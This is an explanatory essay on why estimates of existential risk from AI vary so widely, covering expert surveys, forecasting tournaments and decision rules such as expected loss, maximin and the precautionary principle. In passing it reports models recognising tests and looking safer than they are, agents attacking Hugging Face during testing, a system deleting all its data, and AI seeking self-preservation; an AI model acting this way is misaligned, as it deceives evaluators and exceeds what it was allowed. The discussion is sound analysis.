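Researchers have observed several early steps towards a global catastrophe, but none of the final ones. Better experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. The rest cannot exist unless the catastrophe happens, so people can only estimate its probability, and their estimates range from almost zero to 99%.

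### Why the evidence is missing

The simplest reason the largest risks remain speculative is that there is no past case. People usually estimate the probability of an event from a *reference class*, a set of similar past events. For example, the laboratory that tested police face recognition could estimate the error rate by running many searches and counting the false matches. We can't estimate humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI this way, because we know of no other civilisations that have built it.

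A lack of past cases matters less when there is a well-tested theory. Engineers can predict what load would break a bridge of a new design because they have tested the same physics on other structures. There is no comparable theory for predicting which aims an AI system will acquire in training, or how much power a given level of ability would let it take.

Some dangers may also appear only once AI passes a certain level of ability, so the harm done so far is a poor guide to them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that projecting from the number of deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that figure would be based on present technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

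Tests are an imperfect substitute for real use. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, which may make them look safer than they are. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face under conditions that OpenAI's customers never meet. A realistic test of the last steps towards a catastrophe would itself be dangerous, since it could mean, for example, releasing a deadly virus to find out whether hospitals would cope.

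AI also changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR then tried to study tools from late 2025, but the experiment's design broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on. They feared having to do their normal tasks without AI.

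Those changes bias the comparison. If the people who gain most from AI leave the study, and the others hold back the tasks for which they most want it, the researchers will underestimate its benefit. Programmers had apparently come to value the tools too much for METR to measure their benefit this way. Even so, programming speed is easier to study than whether an AI system would resist its developers.

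The feared events could still happen. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, notes that the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions from human activity would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before scientists reached anything close to consensus. She defends the slowness of science because strict rules about evidence allow people with different starting beliefs to agree eventually, but she fears that with AI the delay could be fatal. However, Arrhenius is a selected example, and judging how much to trust speculative warnings in general would also require counting those that came to nothing.

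### How little a clean record proves

Advanced AI has been in wide use for several years without causing a global catastrophe, and it is tempting to treat those years as evidence of safety. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is the same in every year, p, and that the years are independent of one another. The chance of getting through n years safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were very high, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The *95% upper bound* is the value of p at which a record this good would occur only one time in twenty:

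(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three years, this is 1 minus the cube root of 0.05, or 63%.

| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same formula gives an upper bound of 28% per launch for the space shuttle Challenger after its nine safe flights. Three safe years are too few to rule out a risk of 63% a year, but they are no reason to think the risk is anywhere near that high. They also do little to distinguish between lower risks, since three safe years are 97% likely if the yearly risk is 1% and almost certain if it is one in a million.

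Constant risk is a doubtful assumption for AI, because the systems of one year are not the systems of the next. Suppose instead that the risk is 1% in the first year and doubles every year. The chance of three safe years is then

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 93%

but the chance of a catastrophe in the following three years is 47%. An analyst who judged the future by the first three years would be badly wrong. The risk could also fall if safeguards improve faster than the systems become more dangerous, and then the early years would make the future look worse than it is. Taken at face value, El Louadi's sixty years without an intelligence explosion leave an upper bound of 4.9% a year, but for most of that time no computer could have started one.

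AI failures are probably not independent either, because developers use similar methods and thousands of companies may build on the same model. A single fault could therefore cause problems in many places at once.

Humanity's survival so far may be weak evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because nobody would be alive to examine the record if humanity had died out. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Near misses do not have this problem, since people live to examine them, so an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face can be more informative than several quiet years.

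### The case against using the estimates

Experts have offered probabilities where the record cannot supply them, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these figures. They reposted the essay in 2026, when the subject was more prominent in public debate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by forbidding the open release of AI models, owes a reason it can explain to those who are worse off as a result. Similarly, if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for extinction through AI.

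*Induction* means estimating a probability from similar past cases, called a reference class. It works well for car accidents, where two reasonable choices of class might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. It works less well for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, so anyone forecasting whether Greece would leave had to choose between broader classes, such as failed negotiations, and narrower ones, such as countries that withdraw from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

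*Deduction* means calculating from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to calculate what size of impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. An asteroid follows physical laws, but the danger from AI depends on what developers invent and what governments do. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much weaker than anything in the asteroid model, and it does not address loss of control.

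That leaves *subjective judgement*, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record instead of giving reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can still have an excellent record. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high. Forecasters are commonly graded by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, or by a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely. According to a rough calculation in the essay, telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable certainty would take about a hundred million forecasts on the logarithmic score and about a trillion on the Brier score.

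They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but another of their reasons is less convincing. They say that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should report the upper end of her range, because the logarithmic score imposes an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens. But if she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the best figure to report is the average, 0.505%. This is close to the upper end in orders of magnitude, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the probability that follows from her beliefs.

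The essay is also deliberately one-sided. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out most of the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is not evidence about the size of the risk. They also predict that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, but their objections apply to this forecast too, since it concerns an unprecedented event.

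In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defends the use of numbers, partly because explicit probabilities let others check who has been right about AI progress. In the preface to the repost, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they also generally favour quantitative forecasts and do not accuse anybody of trying to mislead, but they object to treating figures for existential risk as if they came from a validated method. The two sides still disagree about whether someone who predicts AI progress well can also predict extinction, and so far there is no way to find out.

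### Can the steps be estimated one at a time?

A law professor, Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied a few weeks after the essay first appeared. He thinks its principle of legitimacy would invalidate a great deal of existing law, and that regulators have often had to act on risks they could not calculate. He also defends the estimates themselves. Extinction through AI may have no precedent, but he says that its components do, and that one need only multiply their probabilities:

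P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Here A is the development of AI whose general abilities exceed humans', B is a failure to align it with human goals or safety, and C is human extinction as a result. For A, Tokson points to chess, Go and the many other areas where machines already surpass people. For B, he mentions chatbots that threatened their users and a system that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it all. For C, he cites the history of invasive species and the rise in extinctions to between 100 and 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

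The formula is correct, but the answer depends enormously on what one puts into it.

| Probability of each component | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 73% |

One could defend any of these rows with the same precedents. A list of systems that misbehaved shows that B is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody has counted the systems that did what their designers wanted. The history of extinctions is no clearer a guide to C. Humans have caused many species to die out, but many others have survived alongside us, and none of them designed, tested and trained humans as we do AI. Each component therefore requires its own choice of reference class, and any errors multiply. If each of the three inputs differs ninefold, the result differs 729-fold.

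Averages can also be misleading. Suppose an analyst thinks that each component is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, and that the three are unrelated. The average for each is 0.5, so the overall average is 12.5%, as in the middle row. Yet there is a one in two chance that the true risk is below 1%. The average is high mainly because of the one case in eight in which all three components are at 0.9. If the components are instead related, so that all are at 0.1 or all are at 0.9, the average for each is still 0.5, but the overall average rises to 36.5%.

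Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, makes a similar point about inputs that are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he warns against relying on the mean and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. His figure depends on his inputs, just as Tokson's would. Any figure reached by multiplying such inputs covers only one route to extinction, so the total risk could be higher.

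Tokson is still right that dividing the outcome into components makes it possible to learn about some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they say that we can learn nothing about the central questions from the past. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, is a reason to raise one's estimate of B. Dividing the problem helps researchers decide what to investigate, even though it does not give them a reliable overall probability. Tokson does not need an exact one because he would choose policies by their worst outcomes, though that approach has its own difficulties.

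### What AI researchers answer

Tokson also relies on a survey, writing that a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. As of September 2024, the latest survey of this kind was the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which the research group AI Impacts carried out in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues, and the response rate was about 15%.

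One version of the question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high answers. Since the median was 5%, at least half of them said 5% or less, so Tokson's claim is false for this wording.

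The share of surveyed researchers who gave a probability above 10% depended on how the question was worded. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports shares between 41.2% and 51.4% across the wordings, and 38% on a further question. Tokson's majority therefore appears in only one version.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer was highest, at 10%, when the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by *people's inability to control* AI. The general question also covers this outcome, so the specific outcome cannot be more probable than the general one. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the specific story probably also made the danger easier to imagine.

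The next survey brought the general figure up to 10%. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details:

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | About 15% | 10% |
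| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

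These answers, which AI Impacts collected three months after Tokson wrote, narrowly support his claim. Random variation alone could move the result by about 2.5 points in either direction. The low response rate is a bigger problem. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and the 51% represents only about 760 of 1,489 respondents. The true share could be well below half if researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, or well above half if they were too busy or too tired of the subject to do so. Portfolio adds that the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names.

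Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to come, and the question was slightly different, so the figure is weak evidence of what people in general think.

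Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it. The wording of other questions in the survey had a large effect, with researchers giving dates 56 years apart for two outcomes that sound almost the same. In the 2024 answers, they expected an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every *occupation* only by 2098.

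People who give extinction a high probability may still consider other dangers more pressing. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 70% said the same of growing inequality, and 46% of a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when stating their main concern in their own words.

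### Forecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to get more considered answers. In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections, debated the chances of various disasters for months. They could earn money for persuading others. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to see who was right, the institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

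| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight. They are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts, whose question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. Few participants changed their minds, despite the money. In a follow-up study, many of the disagreements rested on general views of the world that had little to do with AI.

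Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who insists on using these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in earlier research. By their own argument, however, a good record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. The superforecasters' lower figures also don't show that the experts are exaggerating, since people used to predicting ordinary events may be slow to expect an extraordinary one.

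The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, mostly asks about developments that people can check within a few years or decades. Experts disagree widely about these too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. But mathematicians can check a proof, so the panel will eventually learn whose judgement was better.

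Careless reporting can make even a careful panel's figures misleading. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP* describes a result that the institute first presented as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that events had most resembled the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The average would be the same if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, and so saw no chance of a majority choosing it. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed out the mistake.

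The Delphi study asked 272 experts about "catastrophic" outcomes, not extinction. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. The experts thought that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome. With reasonable, affordable countermeasures, that number fell to five. A single hurricane can cause a $100 billion loss, so these figures are not evidence of a 10% chance that humanity will end.

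It would also be wrong to add the 18 risks together. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the categories all described the same few events, their combined probability would be close to 10%. The categories do overlap, and the researchers warn against combining them. The choice of experts also matters. Almost all of them had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so they had relevant knowledge, but few people who consider the subject a waste of time took part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 79% of those who gave their region came from North America or Europe and only two people came from Africa.

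Agreement between many sources is weak evidence if they have all copied from one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers centred on 10%, probably because the models had learned from texts that report the surveys. Experts read about the surveys too, so a figure can become common among them partly because it is already well known.

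### Why do experts disagree so much?

Individual researchers' estimates differ even more than the medians do. Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and also said nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The computer scientist Hussein Abbass told the news agency AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific", according to Gulf News.

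*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons for these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. About 10% replied, and 111 people took part. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements rather than giving probabilities, then read a short text about AI and rated the statements again.

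Their answers formed two clusters. Some participants see AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The beliefs within each view are connected, so someone who changes her mind about the off switch would probably have to reconsider several others. This may be why Field found no clear effect from any of the texts, although one was an alarming scenario and another an ordinary news article.

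The least worried participants also knew least about research on AI safety. Only 15% of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But existing worry could also lead people to read about safety, while those who find the idea silly don't bother. The connection is weak. Knowing about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with different goals would seek the same means, such as survival, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated. It therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

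The survey also shows how easy it is to find an apparent consensus. About 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. Since the shares add up to 120%, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. It is sensible to hold both views, but either side could cite these participants in its support.

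### What can the numbers be used for?

The surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe. They show that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few eccentrics, whether the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more is 41% or 51%. Many people who know the technology well consider the danger real, which is a good reason to fund research into it.

Repeated surveys can also reveal changes in opinion if the question and the kind of respondents stay the same. Forecasts of nearer events are even more useful. If people who expect a catastrophe and people who do not can agree on what each group expects to see in the next two years, the outcome will show that some of them were wrong. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute insists in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Unlike an estimated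 10% chance of extinction, forecasts of nearer events can meet that standard.

The estimates are not suitable for a precise cost-benefit calculation, because the result would change by more than 200 million deaths depending on whose forecast a government used. Multiplying the world's population of about 8.3 billion by the superforecasters' median gives about 32 million expected deaths by 2100, while using the AI experts' median gives about 249 million.

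Most estimates also don't make clear what they assume governments will do. A forecaster might give 1% because she thinks AI is harmless, or because she thinks it is very dangerous and expects strict laws. In the second case, if officials took her low figure as a reason not to pass those laws, her estimate would no longer apply. The Delphi study avoids this problem by asking for separate estimates with and without countermeasures. Policymakers need this comparison, although the answers are still only judgements.

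A government can still test a policy against the whole range of estimates. If a duty to report serious incidents would be justified whether the probability of extinction was 0.1% or 10%, legislators would not need to settle which figure is right. A ban on developing more capable AI might be justified at 10% but not at 0.1%, and then the decision would depend on a number that nobody knows how to check. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. It would be reasonable to require that these policies also hold up if the risk turns out to be high.

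## How can known harm to a few be weighed against possible harm to all?

Suppose a government has the money for only one of two measures. The first would certainly spare 100,000 people a grave harm, such as permanent injury. The second would slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe that would harm all 8 billion people alive just as gravely. The usual way to compare them is by *expected loss*:

expected loss = probability × severity

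If severity means the number of people harmed, the first measure prevents an expected loss of 100,000. The second does equally well if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125

or 0.00125 percentage points. A risk of 5%, for example, would have to fall to 4.99875%.

No available method can measure such a small change. The median answer in the surveys of AI researchers rose by 4,000 times as much, five percentage points, between 2023 and 2024. The calculation shows how large a reduction in risk the government would have to expect from the second measure to prefer it, but not whether to expect one that large. Supporters may say that any sensible rule is bound to reduce the risk by at least that much, but a rule could also increase the risk, for instance by driving developers to a country with weaker safeguards, and nobody could measure that either.

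Expected loss gives a good reason not to dismiss a catastrophe just because it is unlikely. The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Doctors in an emergency room treat many people with chest pain as possible heart patients, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Price's benchmark for AI is commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. He considers this rate a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species.

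But Price's principle doesn't determine what a government should do about a risk it takes seriously. A very low probability can justify studying the danger, because a study takes few resources, but a ban is far more burdensome. Price also mentions criminal courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. A needless restriction on AI can also harm people, so a regulator has to compare that harm with the harm of failing to restrict something dangerous.

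### When huge stakes outweigh everything

Multiplying probability by severity can lead to conclusions that most people reject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that about 10¹⁶ people might live over the next billion years, and calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would therefore be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. On this reasoning, a government that had to choose between the two should let the million people die, even though nobody could detect such a small change in probability.

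*Fanaticism* is the view that even a tiny probability can outweigh any certain benefit if the stakes are high enough. Its best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You don't believe him, but however improbable you find his story, he can name a number of victims so large that handing over the wallet has the lower expected loss.

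Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* similarly complains that once extinction from AI is on one side of the calculation, almost any harm on the other looks tolerable. The article contrasts this with the work of the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. The physicists took an extreme danger seriously without exaggerating it, but they had a well-tested theory to calculate with, which AI researchers lack. The demand for better evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what a government should do until the evidence arrives.

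One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the result depends on how finely one describes the danger. An analyst could divide a 1% risk into 20,000 scenarios, each with a probability of one in two million, and ignore them all. Another way is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. Near the ceiling, though, saving ten billion more people would count for almost nothing.

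The philosopher Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism leads to even worse problems than accepting it. One is that people who reject it must turn down trades that look attractive. Suppose you can certainly save 1,000 people and are offered a 99.9% chance of saving 10,000 instead. Most people would accept, and would accept again if the next offer multiplied the chance by 0.999 and the number of people by ten. After about 13,800 such trades, the chance of saving anybody is less than one in a million. Anyone who objects to this result has to say which trade was the mistake. Wilkinson also points out that without fanaticism, the right choice can depend on remote events that it does not affect, even events in ancient Egypt. For example, if total value has a ceiling, how much a new benefit counts depends on how much good the world has already contained.

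This dispute is unresolved, but it may matter less for AI than it seems to. In reply to the mugging objection, Price says that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the total risk, but a policy's value depends on how much it changes the risk, and that change could be tiny even if the total is 10%. A better reply is that acting on small probabilities is often sensible. The break-even change of 0.00125 percentage points is one chance in 80,000, and people fasten their seat belts against a much smaller chance of a serious crash on any one journey. However, researchers have measured how much seat belts help, which they have not done for AI policies.

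### Three policies compared

A government usually has more than two options. The following table gives invented losses for three policies, depending on whether advanced AI turns out to be dangerous. The losses could be in any unit that lets us add deaths, costs and lost benefits together.

| Policy | Loss if the danger is real | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 1,000 | 0 |
| Duties to report and test | 400 | 5 |
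| Strict limits on what developers may build | 100 | 60 |

If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected losses are

no rules: 1,000p

duties: 400p + 5(1 − p)

strict limits: 100p + 60(1 − p)

Duties have a lower expected loss than no rules when p is above 5 ÷ 605, or about 0.8%. Strict limits have a lower expected loss than duties when p is above 55 ÷ 355, or about 15.5%. A government that accepted the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would choose no rules. It would choose duties if it accepted the AI experts' median of 3%, or the medians of 5% and 10% from the surveys of AI researchers, and strict limits if it accepted the researchers' mean of 18.3%. These estimates are unreliable and are for slightly different outcomes, but duties are the best choice over a wide range of probabilities.

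Two other decision rules do not use probabilities. Under *maximin*, the government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The policies' worst losses are 1,000, 400 and 100, so it chooses strict limits.

Under *minimax regret*, the decision-maker asks how much worse off it could be if it chose the wrong policy. Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the lowest loss any of the policies would have produced in the same circumstances. For example, if the danger is real, strict limits produce the lowest loss, 100. Duties produce a loss of 400, so their regret is 400 − 100 = 300.

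| Policy | Regret if the danger is real | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Duties to report and test | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| Strict limits | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The government again chooses strict limits, because their largest regret is the smallest.

Two of the three rules favour strict limits because, in this table, the loss from imposing them needlessly is small compared with the harm they prevent. This does not show that strict limits are right. Suppose that they would stop AI from helping to cure several diseases, so that the loss from imposing them needlessly is 350 instead of 60. Minimax regret would then favour duties, whose largest regret is still 300. Maximin would still favour strict limits, unless that loss rose above 400. By expected loss, strict limits would be best only if the danger were more than 53% likely.

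How well duties work matters just as much. If they reduced the loss from a real danger to 150 instead of 400, with the rest of the original table unchanged, minimax regret would favour them, and strict limits would have the lower expected loss only if the probability that the danger is real were above 52%. People who disagree about strict limits may therefore agree about the probability of catastrophe but disagree about how well milder rules work, which is easier to investigate.

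The table also shows how extinction can dominate the comparison. If every loss in the first column is 1,000 times larger and the second column stays the same, duties become better than no rules at a probability of 0.0008%, and strict limits become better than duties at 0.018%. Even the superforecasters' median would then justify strict limits. The size of the loss now decides the result instead of the quality of the evidence, which is the complaint about fanaticism.

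### Precaution against the worst case

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Its weak form only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, while its strong form requires those who create a possible danger to prove that their activity is safe. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the principle already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, though they concede that its exact legal content is disputed.

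In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A hospital that uses a new diagnostic system might harm patients whose illnesses the system misses, but refusing to use it might harm patients whose illnesses only the system would have found. A regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could neither permit the system nor forbid it.

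Sunstein still supports precaution in some cases. Sunstein (2005), *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, proposes an *anti-catastrophe principle* for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can establish. For these risks, regulators might do best to follow maximin and eliminate the worst of the worst-case scenarios. Sunstein (2006), *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives a political reason for a similar principle. Politicians may delay without good reason when they must pay for protection now but its benefits are far off.

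In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) examines when maximin makes sense, including for AI. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions: the probabilities must be unknown, the worst outcome must be unacceptable, and the people choosing must care little about what they could gain by taking the risk. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In Gardiner's example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

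AI does not clearly meet the condition about gains. Sunstein says eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But when a precaution requires giving up almost nothing, hardly anybody needs a special principle to justify it. For the difficult cases in between, he suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the other bad ones, and what people would lose by preventing it. For example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, with unknown odds. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but the possible loss is so small that a ban would be unreasonable.

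Sometimes a regulator can decide with even less information. In another of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulator doesn't need to know the probabilities to see that the regulation is worth having.

One of Sunstein's objections to maximin bears directly on groups that AI is already harming. A society might face many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser but still serious harms, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin and spends heavily on preventing even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the harms that will almost certainly happen. He nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

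A government can also pay to preserve its ability to prevent a harm later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends buying such an "option" when the harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood. Reporting and testing requirements could serve this purpose for AI. A government that knows who is training the most powerful systems, and has the authority to stop them, can impose strict limits if evidence of danger grows, but this won't help if the catastrophe comes without warning.

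Tokson is more confident that maximin suits AI, because the technology's future is uncertain and many experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. He described SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. The California bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

Tokson avoids the absurd cases by requiring that the risk of catastrophe be more than trivial. His regulator must therefore still make some judgement about probability, for which he relies on surveys. He also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if its benefits seemed smaller than those of the innovation it prevented. A strict follower of maximin could not accept this. In the original table, she would prefer strict limits to duties even if imposing them needlessly caused a loss of 399, because their worst loss would still be one unit lower than that of duties. Tokson's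 argument makes a good case for some regulation before the probabilities are known, but does not show how strict it should be.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) sets out the strictest version of precaution, under which nobody should take an action that might cause severe global harm to public health or the environment without near-certainty that it is safe. The argument is based on the mathematics of *ruin*, a loss from which a system cannot recover.

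Maximizing expected value can lead to almost certain ruin when a gamble is repeated. Suppose someone stakes everything she owns on a coin toss. Heads triples her wealth and tails takes all of it. On average each toss multiplies her wealth by 1.5, so by expected value she should always play again. After ten tosses the average outcome is about 58 times her original wealth, but the chance that she has anything left is only 1 in 1,024. The average is high only because she would be extremely rich in that one case. Small risks of ruin also accumulate. A society that takes 100 independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of ruin, has only about a 37% chance of surviving them all (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

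The argument is a good reason to look at a series of risks together and not to treat extinction as a very large ordinary loss. It works less well as a reason to forbid any particular technology. Nobody can be nearly certain that a powerful new AI system is safe, so the rule would forbid any system that someone could plausibly suspect of threatening the world. And if AI could help to stop a pandemic that would otherwise end civilisation, both developing it and forbidding it would carry a risk of ruin, and Sunstein's objection would apply again.

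Much also depends on which technologies count as threats of ruin. Taleb and colleagues placed genetically modified organisms in this category but not nuclear energy, whose possible harm they considered more limited and better understood. Sunstein says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples of worst-case reasoning, and he takes this as a warning about applying such reasoning to particular cases.

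### What totals leave out

The same total harm can be distributed very differently. If 1,000 people each lost ten years of life, the total loss would be about the same as if ten million people each lost nine hours. Most people would consider the first case much worse, but a regulator who only adds up the lost time would treat them as about equal.

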